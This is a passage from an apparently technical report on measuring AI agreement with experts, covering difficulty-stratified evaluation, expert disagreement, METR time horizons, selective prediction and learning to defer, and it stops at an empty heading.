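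On ten of the essays, the three examiners agreed with each other as much as three leading models did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 for both groups. The other five essays answered a question about when a company director's actions bind the company. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the matter, and the grading rules don't cover that omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. On these five essays, the examiners' alpha fell to −0.34.

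On the three most disputed essays, 22 of the 26 AI judges gave average scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three gave scores between those of the lenient and strict examiners. The other, GPT-5.4 Nano, averaged 2.33 but did not consistently score as low as the strict examiner. The lenient group included models of every size and price. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that developers who choose the judge that agrees most with a panel will favour the majority's reading, because a judge that shared the minority's reading would agree with the panel less.

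Such a judge can appear to agree with experts better than they agree with each other. When an essay splits the examiners two to one, only one of the three pairs of examiners agrees, but a judge that sides with the majority agrees with two of the three examiners. If all five disputed essays split this way and everybody agreed on the other ten, the examiners would agree with each other 78% of the time and with the judge 89% of the time. The judge's figure would be higher because it always sided with the majority on essays whose correct grade was unsettled.

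A model's agreement with experts on a case can't exceed the share of experts who give the most common answer. If examiners split two to one, that limit is 67%. Agreement may therefore fall on hard cases even for a model as good as any expert, because the experts themselves disagree about the right answer.

### Comparing the model with experts on the same cases

To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator can measure how often experts agree with each other on the same kind of case. At least two experts have to judge every case independently. For each case, the evaluator calculates two figures:

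expert–expert agreement = share of pairs of experts who give the same answer,

model–expert agreement = share of experts who give the model's answer.

The evaluator then averages each figure over the cases in a group of similar difficulty and compares the two. In the main example, where 5% of cases are hard, what the imitator's 40% agreement on hard cases means depends on the experts:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
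|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator agrees with an expert | 99% | 40% | 96.05% |
| Experts agree with each other, if most hard cases have a settled answer | 99% | 90% | 98.55% |
| Experts agree with each other, if few do | 99% | 45% | 96.30% |

If experts agree with each other on 90% of hard cases, the imitator's agreement with them is 50 percentage points lower. If they agree on only 45%, it is 5 points lower, and most of the imitator's disagreements are of a kind experts also have with one another. Over all cases, the 50-point gap shrinks to 2.5 points, so the overall figures alone would hide it.

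Weilnhammer and colleagues made this comparison for their psychiatric cases as a whole, using ratings from 50 clinicians. Two clinicians agreed on a case's urgency 63% of the time, while a clinician and a chatbot agreed 58% of the time. Clinicians agreed less on the two middle urgency levels, where the chatbots had also been less accurate than on emergencies, so some of the chatbots' apparent errors may reflect cases without a settled answer.

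To check this, the researchers looked only at the 62 vignettes on which at least 75% of clinicians chose the same level:

| Level chosen by at least 75% of clinicians | Vignettes | Chatbots chose the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 18 | 60% |
| Within a week | 6 | 29% |
| Within 24–48 hours | 9 | 67% |
| Immediately | 29 | 92% |

The chatbots still did worst on cases that needed care within a week, though the clinicians largely agreed about them, so disagreement among experts can't explain that result. Disagreement did affect the original scores, though. Clinicians reached this level of agreement on 11 of the vignettes that the researchers had intended as "within a week", but they placed five of the 11 at "within 24–48 hours". The original scoring marked a chatbot wrong if it did the same.

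The comparison is only as good as the experts' judgments. In the ChatGPT Health study, the three physicians agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.90. All three were among the study's authors, and they worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. The 50 clinicians who rated psychiatric cases had a kappa of 0.50. They spent less than two minutes on each vignette, and only one was recorded as a psychiatrist, though the specialty of most was unknown. The two groups judged different cases, so the gap may have several causes. But hurried experts will disagree more than careful ones, which makes a mediocre model look as good as an expert. The comparison should therefore use judgments from experts who took as long as they normally would over a hard case.

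Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a clinician to review 15 chatbot answers whose scores were in dispute. For all 15, the clinician agreed with at least one of the two AI judges about what the chatbot had recommended. But the clinician's own view of the right advice fell within the original study's accepted range in only 6 cases. Most of the dispute was about the right medical advice rather than how the judges had read the answers.

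Experts can agree and still be wrong, as they were about the cancers that everyone missed in the breast-screening study. When the outcome later becomes known, it is a better test than agreement. When it doesn't, the comparison requires many expert judgments. The psychiatric study collected 664 clinician ratings, yet only six vignettes were in the group on which the chatbots did worst.

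## How can agreement be measured separately for easy and hard cases?

Comparing an imitator with experts on cases of similar difficulty takes a way to sort cases by difficulty and enough expert judgments on the hard ones. The usual method is *difficulty-stratified evaluation*, in which an evaluator divides the cases into groups, or *strata*, and measures agreement in each. It has five steps:

1. Choose a measure of difficulty before looking at the imitator's answers.
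2. Sort the cases into strata, such as easy and hard, and record what share of all cases falls in each.
3. Draw a random sample from each stratum and have the expert decide every case in it.
4. Report the imitator's agreement rate in each stratum, with its margin of error.
5. To get a single figure, average these rates, weighting each stratum by how common its cases are or by their stakes.

The average in the last step is

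Σ Wₖ × aₖ,

where aₖ is the agreement rate in stratum k, and the weights Wₖ add up to 1. In the main example, the hard cases have a weight of 0.05 by frequency and 0.84 by stakes, which gives the familiar averages of 96% and 49%. An evaluator who samples equal numbers of easy and hard cases and forgets to reweight them gets about 70%, which is wrong for either purpose.

### How to spend 1,000 expert labels

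Suppose that the expert has time to label 1,000 cases. An agreement rate a measured on n cases has a standard error of

√(a × (1 − a) / n).

A random sample of 1,000 cases contains about 50 hard ones. If the imitator agrees with the expert on 40% of those, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 26% to 54%. With 500 hard cases, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and the interval runs from 36% to 44%. Reducing the number of easy cases from 950 to 500 to make room for them raises the standard error for easy cases only from 0.3 points to 0.4.

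The best split depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. For a weighted average over strata, *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the smallest standard error for a fixed number of labels n. It assigns stratum k

nₖ = n × Wₖσₖ / Σⱼ Wⱼσⱼ

labels, where σₖ = √(aₖ(1 − aₖ)). A stratum gets more labels if it counts for more in the average, or if the imitator's agreement there is harder to predict from case to case. For stake-weighted agreement, Wσ is 0.84 × 0.49 = 0.412 for hard cases and 0.16 × 0.0995 = 0.016 for easy ones, so about 96% of the labels should go to hard cases. For the plain agreement rate, only 21% should.

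This table gives standard errors in percentage points for four ways of dividing the 1,000 labels:

| Labels on hard cases | Agreement on hard cases | Agreement on easy cases | Plain agreement rate | Stake-weighted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (as in a random sample) | 6.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| 206 (best for the plain rate) | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 963 (best for the stake-weighted rate) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

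An even split is a good compromise because it is close to the best split for both averages. The extreme split leaves only 37 easy cases, and an imitator that fails on 1% of easy cases has a 69% chance of passing all 37.

Neyman's formula requires the agreement rates that the evaluator is trying to find, so people start with a small pilot sample or a guess. The guess can be rough. If the evaluator expected 90% agreement on hard cases instead of 40%, the formula would still assign them 94% of the labels. Differences in labeling time matter more. If each label in stratum k takes the expert time cₖ, the best allocation makes the number of labels in each stratum proportional to Wₖσₖ/√cₖ. If a hard case takes 25 times as long as an easy one, the hard cases' share of the labels falls from 96% to 84%.

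All of this assumes that the evaluator can tell which cases are hard before the expert labels them. Nobody knows how long a case will take an expert until the expert has decided it, so the evaluator has to sort cases by something known beforehand, such as the length of a patient's record. Suppose a rough flag of this kind marks 10% of cases, including 80% of the hard ones. The expert labels 500 flagged cases and 500 others, and notes which are hard. The sample then contains about 200 hard cases from the flagged group and five or six from the rest. Because the evaluator sampled flagged cases at nine times the rate of the others, each of those five or six has to count nine times as much as a flagged one. The standard error on hard cases is about 5 points, compared with 7 for a random sample and 2.2 if the evaluator could identify hard cases in advance. Most of the error comes from the few hard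 cases that the flag missed.

### Ways to measure difficulty

| Measure | What the evaluator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | Timed decisions by competent people | Times vary between people and can be long for other reasons |
| Expert disagreement | At least two independent judgments of every case | Experts also disagree when a case has no settled answer |
| Human solve rates | Many people's attempts at the same cases | Rarely available outside puzzles and exams |
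| Failures of other models | Several models and known answers | Models and people may find different cases hard |
| Item response theory | Results of many people or models on many cases | Usually assumes that one number can describe a case's difficulty |

The time an expert needs for a task comes closest to what "hard" means here, but it is difficult to measure. METR uses it to rate the software tasks in its tests of AI systems. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), about four engineers usually attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, METR had to use an expert's estimate instead.

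Leaving out the people who failed makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that METR's estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete rise by 28–47% when failed attempts are taken into account. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as two people usually differ, those estimates would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Stratified evaluation is less sensitive to this kind of error, because the same cases are still the longest 5% if every time is too short by the same factor.

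Errors in measuring difficulty do more harm when they differ from case to case, because they put cases in the wrong stratum and make the imitator look more reliable on hard cases than it is. Suppose an evaluator uses expert disagreement to identify hard cases. Three experts answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right on 99% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. They will be unanimous on 37% of the hard cases, sometimes because all three are wrong, and will split on 3% of the easy ones. Out of 10,000 cases, 500 of them hard, the experts split on about 315 hard cases and 282 easy ones. If the evaluator labels every split case "hard", nearly half the cases with that label are easy. If the imitator's true agreement rates are still 99% and 40%, its measured rates will be about 98% when the experts are unanimous and 68% when they split. The measured gap is therefore 30 points instead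 of the true 59.

### Item response theory

A raw solve rate depends on who attempted the case. If only strong players try a difficult chess puzzle, many of them will solve it and it will look easy. *Item response theory* deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the items and the ability of the people at the same time. In a common version, the chance that respondent j answers item i correctly is

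1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ))).

Here θⱼ is the respondent's ability and bᵢ is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the respondent has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination parameter aᵢ sets how sharply the item separates strong respondents from weak ones. A respondent whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if aᵢ is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. For multiple-choice questions, statisticians often add a parameter c for the chance of guessing correctly, and the formula becomes c + (1 − c) times the expression above.

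A model in which every item has the same discrimination is called a Rasch model, and Kordi and colleagues used one. The scale has no natural zero, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions. A difficulty of 2.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and an evaluator has to explain it through examples or tie it to something familiar, such as how long the item takes a person.

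The model also assumes that a single number, b, can describe a case's difficulty. A case that requires medical knowledge and one that requires careful arithmetic may have the same b, yet one imitator may fail only on the first and another only on the second. Similarly, in Cong and colleagues' study of AI judges, people and AI judges had trouble with different items.

### Calling a case hard because the imitator failed on it

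Measuring agreement separately requires a way to sort cases into easy and hard that doesn't depend on which ones the imitator got wrong. If the hard cases were simply the ones it got wrong, every imitator would have 100% agreement on easy cases and 0% on hard ones, and the argument about hard cases would be true by definition.

The mistake usually takes a milder form. Suppose an evaluator runs five models, including the imitator, and counts a case as hard if at least one of them fails. If each model fails independently on a random 4% of cases, about 18% of cases will count as hard. The imitator will appear to fail on 22% of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. If the evaluator instead uses only the other four models to identify hard cases, the imitator's failure rate will be the correct 4% in both groups.

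The evaluator should decide which cases are easy and which are hard without using the imitator's results. Waymo's difficulty model meets this requirement because it was not trained on the planners that the researchers later evaluated. Lukasik and colleagues' "worst classes" do not meet it, because they depend on the results of the model being evaluated. When difficulty is estimated from thousands of models, as in Kordi and colleagues' study, including or excluding any one model makes no difference to the estimates.

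Leaving the imitator out of the difficulty measure is not always enough, because models that share training data or a common ancestor tend to fail on the same cases. This may have affected Sun and colleagues' tiers of mathematics problems. An evaluator can check by re-sorting the cases with a measure from another source, such as human solve rates, and seeing whether the gap in agreement between easy and hard cases remains.

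### Hard for people and hard for models

A measure of difficulty based on people may sort the same cases very differently from one based on models. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou and colleagues found that language models failed more often on tasks that people expected to be hard. But the models also failed on some easy tasks, and no level of difficulty was low enough for users to stop checking the answers. Those models are now long out of date, and newer work suggests that the match between human and machine difficulty depends heavily on the kind of task.

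Software is one of the areas where human completion time works better as a measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian fitted an item response model to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and compared each task's difficulty for AI with the time it took people. Human time predicted AI difficulty well over the whole range, from seconds to many hours, but barely predicted it between 2 and 30 minutes. An evaluator who labeled 3-minute tasks "easy" and 25-minute tasks "hard" would find little difference between the two groups, and might wrongly conclude that the system was equally reliable on all tasks.

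Nguyen and Fithian also cite two studies, one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of economically useful tasks, in which human time was a poor guide throughout. This fits Kordi and colleagues' results for question-answering models.

The right measure of difficulty depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone deciding whether an imitator can replace an expert needs to know which cases people find hard, because those are the cases people hired the expert for. Someone looking for the imitator's weak spots will do better with cases that other models get wrong. If the two measures give different results, reporting both is more useful than choosing one. For example, an imitator that agrees with the expert on 95% of the cases that are hard for people, but only 60% of those that are hard for other models, is a good substitute for most of the expert's work but fails in ways the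 expert would not expect.

### Reporting success as a curve

Two strata are a crude summary, since difficulty has no natural boundary between easy and hard. With enough data, an evaluator can plot agreement or success against difficulty instead. METR's *time horizon* is the best-known summary of such a curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

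chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a human expert and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. It measures how hard a task the system can do, and has nothing to do with how long the system works. The tasks have answers that a program can check, so the curve shows success rather than agreement with an expert, but an evaluator can fit the same curve to agreement.

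METR estimates that horizons grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had too few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

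METR has since added much longer tasks, and it published new results in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them.

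Equal steps on this scale don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty. Because the tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Human time also means different things in different places. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company reports how often its coding agents completed research tasks for its own staff:

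| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what METR's horizons would suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI systems reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear or impossible requests. Extending METR's older results to current models gives estimates 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam says someone who knows the work well might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, probably because real work is messier than a self-contained test. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a curve from one workload to predict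 an imitator's reliability on another.

Chess offers a cleaner scale. Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026), in *D-Skill*, had a language model compare how a strong model and a weaker one worked on the same puzzles, and write a guide for the weaker one. To test the guide, they took 50 Lichess puzzles from each of four rating bands between 400 and 2000, which is a stratified sample. They then fitted the curve

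chance of solving a puzzle rated r = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β(r − 1200)/400))).

Here α sets the chance of solving a puzzle rated 1200, and β, which is negative, sets how quickly that chance falls as ratings rise. The model's estimated rating is the puzzle rating at which it has a 50% chance of success, 1200 − 400α/β.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2% | 1058 |
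| Claude Haiku 4.5 with the guide | 52.5% | 1286 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, the model it learned from | 56.2% | 1383 |

The share of puzzles solved depends on which puzzles the researchers chose. Including more from the easiest band would have raised all three percentages but left the ratings about the same. People are rated on the same scale, so a reader can also compare the models with human players.

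### From 50% to 99%

A horizon or rating at 50% success is useful for tracking progress, but nobody would replace an expert with an imitator that fails half the time. By May 2026, METR's horizon estimate for Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours. That month, the critic Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% threshold does not address reliability at all, and that there were no data for 95% or 99%.

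METR does publish a horizon for 80% success, which Naam gives as 4 hours for the same model. These two figures are enough to fix the logistic curve, and they give β = 1. The rest of the curve then follows:

| Required chance of success | Longest task, if the curve holds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |

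The horizon at 99% is about a hundredth of the horizon at 50%. That figure depends mostly on the formula, because the data used to fit the curve come from its middle. Two curves can match there and still differ at high success rates. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates human times from the results of AI models, found that the leading models at the time had a horizon of about 2 hours at 50% success and 40 minutes at 80%. A logistic curve through these points puts the 99% horizon at about 3.1 minutes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) considers a curve in which the chance of success decays exponentially with task length. With a 50% horizon of 2 hours, that curve gives 39 minutes at 80%, almost exactly what *BRIDGE* found, but only 1.7 minutes at 99%.

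A 99% horizon may not exist. If 2% of tasks have unclear instructions or a faulty test, no system can succeed more than 98% of the time at any task length. A logistic curve cannot show this ceiling because it rises towards 100% on short tasks. METR gives this sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would also require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and time. METR expects the horizon at higher levels of reliability to grow at a similar pace, because the trends at 50% and 80% are so alike. That may well be right, but the 99% horizon would not catch up with the 50% horizon by growing at the same rate. If it stays at a hundredth of the 50% horizon and both double every 3.6 months, it is always about two years behind.

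The chess ratings have the same limitation. If the models' curves were as steep as the standard Elo formula, a model would solve 99% of puzzles only when they were rated about 800 points below it. For Sonnet 5, those puzzles would be rated below 600, but the easiest puzzle in the test was rated 649.

For an imitator that has to be right 99% of the time, direct measurement is safer than a fitted curve. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% requires 299 cases without a failure. These have to be different cases from the stratum that matters, since repeating a task adds much less information than trying a new one.

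### Groups that nobody thought to define

Cases that look equally difficult can still differ a lot. METR's page gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of a little over 2 hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 systems. If runs were independent and the time a task takes people were all that mattered, all of a system's runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. Something besides length also affects whether a system can do a task, and a curve plotted against length averages over that factor.

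Evaluators could separate easy cases from hard ones by the kind of work involved. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Evaluators could also sort tasks by how much judgment they take. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design tests for its own research, and that its staff found none of the tests good enough to use.

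Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who named hidden stratification, tested a network that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung already showed one. The researchers measured the chance that the network would rate a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without. It was 94% for patients with a drain and 77% for patients without one. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a correct reading. Sorting the X-rays by difficulty might not have revealed this, because a radiologist can easily see a large collapse with or without a drain.

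Three methods can help find groups of cases on which a model does poorly. A specialist can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test cases accordingly, but this works only for the groups the specialist thinks of. Someone can also search the model's errors for a common feature. Or an algorithm can cluster similar cases, and a person can then check whether any cluster with a high error rate is a meaningful group.

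Searching through errors brings back the problem of circularity, because some group will often look bad by chance. If an evaluator divides 1,000 labelled cases into 20 groups of 50, and the imitator's true agreement rate is 96% in every group, there is still a 63% chance that at least one group will show agreement of 90% or less. An evaluator who finds such a group should therefore write down what defines it, draw new cases that fit, and measure agreement again on only those cases.

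## Can the imitator recognise hard cases and pass them to the expert?

An imitator that fails on hard cases can still be useful if it answers the easy ones and leaves the hard ones to the expert, much as Fu and colleagues' router left single tokens to a larger model. This works only if the system can pick out the risky cases before anyone knows the right answers.

### Coverage and selective risk

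*Selective prediction* lets a model decline some cases. The system has a predictor f, which produces an answer f(x) to case x, and a selector g, where g(x) is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it declines. Most selectors compute a confidence score for the answer and compare it with a threshold. Over n cases,

coverage = (1/n) × Σᵢ g(xᵢ),

selective risk = Σᵢ g(xᵢ)eᵢ / Σᵢ g(xᵢ),

where eᵢ is 1 if the predictor's answer to case i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence score is any good, also lowers the risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the *risk–coverage curve*. Researchers often summarise it by the area underneath, which is smaller for a better system.

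Two systems are hard to compare unless they answer the same share of questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all questions, the first model answers 0.05% wrong and about 5% right, while the second answers 8% wrong and 72% right. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

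### When to ask the expert

The oldest rule for declining comes from C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, declining costs c, and the model's answer has probability p of being right. Answering then has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the model should answer if

1 − p < c

and decline otherwise.

The rule requires an estimate of p. A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probability of the top answer is the best possible confidence score for a calibrated classifier, but that calibrated probabilities are often impossible to obtain for open-ended outputs such as image captions, which have no fixed list of alternatives.

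Chow's rule can also serve as a marking scheme. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues give a model 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − τ, which is better than abstaining only if p is greater than τ. With τ = 0.85, one wrong answer cancels out almost six right ones.

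Both versions treat all errors as equally bad. If a wrong answer costs s, the stakes of the case, and asking the expert costs c, the model should defer when

(1 − p) × s > c.

Suppose an error on an easy case carries a loss of 1, an error on a hard case a loss of 100, and asking the expert a loss of 2. Easy cases are then never worth deferring, while a hard case is worth deferring if the chance of error is above 2%. A selector that uses only confidence would defer an easy case with 60% confidence before a hard case with 97% confidence, although the expected loss from answering is 0.4 for the easy case and 3 for the hard one.

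### Deferring one case in ten

Suppose the imitator in the main example defers 10% of its cases to an expert who is always right. These cases could be selected by the imitator's confidence or by a rough flag based on the length of a patient's record, like the one that marked 10% of cases and caught 80% of the hard ones. Out of 10,000 cases, that flag sends the expert 400 of the 500 hard cases and 600 easy ones. The imitator keeps 8,900 easy cases and 100 hard ones. If it fails at its usual rates, it gets 89 of the easy ones and 60 of the hard ones wrong, so its agreement rate on the cases it keeps is 98.3%. These errors account for 89 + 60 × 100 = 6,089 of the 59,500 total units of stakes, so the whole system's stake-weighted agreement is about 90%.

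| Cases deferred | Share of hard cases caught | Agreement on cases the imitator keeps | Stake-weighted agreement of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 96.1% | 49% |
| 10%, at random | 10% | 96.1% | 54% |
| 10%, weak selector | 30% | 96.7% | 65% |
| 10%, good selector | 80% | 98.3% | 90% |
| 10%, perfect selector | 100% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

Replacing the weak selector with the good one raises the agreement rate by only 1.6 percentage points, but it raises stake-weighted agreement by 25 points. A developer who looked only at the agreement rate might decide that the better selector was not worth building.

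Deferring 10% of cases can leave the expert with much more than 10% of the work. If a hard case takes 25 times as long as an easy one, the cases that the good selector defers would take 48% of the time the expert needs for all 10,000, and the weak selector's would take 21%. The imitator would have answered about three-quarters of the good selector's deferred cases correctly, so much of the expert's time on them would go into confirming answers that were already right.

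### Experts who make mistakes

No expert is always right. Experts disagree with one another, as the Thai bar examiners did, and they get tired. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

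Suppose that the expert in the example is right on 99% of easy cases and 90% of hard ones, and that the imitator's 99% and 40% are also accuracy rates. With the good selector, the stake-weighted share of right decisions then falls from 90% to 83%. If the expert were right on only 40% of hard cases, passing them to the expert would not raise the share of right decisions.

*Learning to defer* takes the expert's abilities into account when training the selector. Let r(x) be 1 if the system defers case x and 0 if it answers. Training minimises the average of

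(1 − r(x)) × [imitator is wrong] + r(x) × [expert is wrong],

where each bracket is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the imitator. An uncertain imitator should therefore keep a case if the expert would probably do worse. For example, passing the extremely hard mathematics problems to R1 would seldom have helped its student, because R1 usually failed on them too.

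This policy ignores the expert's time. Many developers treat the expert's answer as correct by definition, and the policy would then defer everything. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) avoids this by adding a cost c for calling the expert, so that the system defers only if the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than c. Without the term for the expert's errors, the objective is Chow's again. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) also separates the cost of an expert's mistake from the cost of consulting that expert. With stakes included, the rule becomes: defer when

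s × (chance that the imitator is wrong − chance that the expert is wrong) > c.

A common training method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each training case, the loss is

−log P(correct answer) − [expert is right] × log P(defer),

where the probabilities of all the answers and of "defer" add up to 1. The network learns to give "defer" a high probability on the kinds of case that the expert gets right, and it defers when "defer" has the highest probability of all. The method needs both the expert's answer and the correct one for every training case, which is expensive if the expert is slow.

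The usual version also assumes that the expert is equally good at all times. Mou and colleagues gave the selector a record of whether the expert's recent answers had been right, so that it could defer less often when the expert's accuracy was dropping. Their system was more accurate than standard learning to defer at classifying photographs, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech. The experts were simulated, though some followed the accuracy curves of real annotators. A deployed system would also have this record only for the cases it deferred, and only if somebody checked the expert's answers.

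### How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

In May 2026, Phalod's *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* tested *self-verification*, in which a model answers a question and is then asked whether its answer is true. The probability it gives to "True" is the confidence score. Phalod compared this score with the average and total log-probability of the words in the answer, neither of which needs a second prompt. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

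| Cases declined | Error on ARC-Challenge | Error on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 47.1% |
| 20%, by average log-probability | 36.9% | 44.4% |
| 20%, by self-verification | 27.1% | 39.5% |
| 20%, by total log-probability | 23.5% | 37.5% |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification came close to the lowest error rate possible when declining 20% of answers. If every declined answer had been wrong, the error rate would have been (39.8 − 20)/80, or 24.8%. The actual rate was 27.1%, so about nine in ten of the declined answers were wrong. Total log-probability, which takes less compute than self-verification's second prompt, had an error rate below 24.8%. This was possible only because it also selects the answers, and it must have selected better ones.

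Self-verification worked less well on TruthfulQA. With its error rate held to 10%, Qwen2.5-7B could have answered 46% of the questions on ARC-Challenge but only 0.3% on TruthfulQA. For the smallest model tested, TinyLlama-1.1B, a randomly chosen right answer on TruthfulQA had a higher self-verification score than a randomly chosen wrong one only 36% of the time, so withholding its lowest-scoring answers would have raised the error rate among the rest. Phalod tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, so the results may not apply to larger models or open-ended work.

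A selector can also work on one set of questions and fail on a similar one. Terven and colleagues used Qwen3-14B to generate 8,000 answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection, marked them right or wrong, and trained a copy of the model to predict the marks. On new TriviaQA questions, the system answered 30.9% with an error rate of 14.5%. A simpler filter, based on the original model's confidence, answered 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0%. But on NQ-Open, another collection of factual questions, the trained selector scored worse than a system that always declined. The researchers had calibrated it on TriviaQA and did not adjust it for NQ-Open.

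Some systems decide whether to delegate before they attempt an answer, so they can avoid failed attempts. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. One version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics problems itself, very close to the 81.8% it could solve. But it often chose the wrong ones, and only 79.0% of its decisions were correct. Always choosing to solve the problem would have been correct 81.8% of the time. A version trained by reinforcement learning made the correct decision 87.8% of the time.

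Training a model to assess its own abilities can damage them. Qwen3-4B kept just 13% of its original performance on mathematics when Yang and colleagues trained it to output only the decision, but kept all of it when they used reinforcement learning.

Developers also train models to say "I don't know" by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues compared one such method, TruthRL, with a simple confidence threshold on the original model, at the same coverage. The threshold used semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between several answers to the same question. On average, the original model had got wrong about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined and 85% of those the threshold declined. TruthRL still had a lower error rate, because the training had also improved its answers. Developers might therefore do better to train for accuracy first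 and then add a threshold, which also makes coverage easy to adjust.

Without instructions, a model may keep answering when its confidence is far too low for high-stakes work. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, a language model from Google, was more likely to decline when its confidence was low, but usually kept answering until its confidence fell below 39%. By Chow's rule, that threshold makes sense only if declining is about 60% as bad as an error.

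Low confidence can also mean either that the model's answer may be wrong or that the question has no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) set limits on how often a model could answer wrongly and how often it could answer unanswerable questions. With one confidence threshold, a model with 8 billion parameters could give only 31% of its correct answers without exceeding the limits. With one threshold for wrong answers and another for unanswerable questions, it could give 75%.

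### Errors made with high confidence

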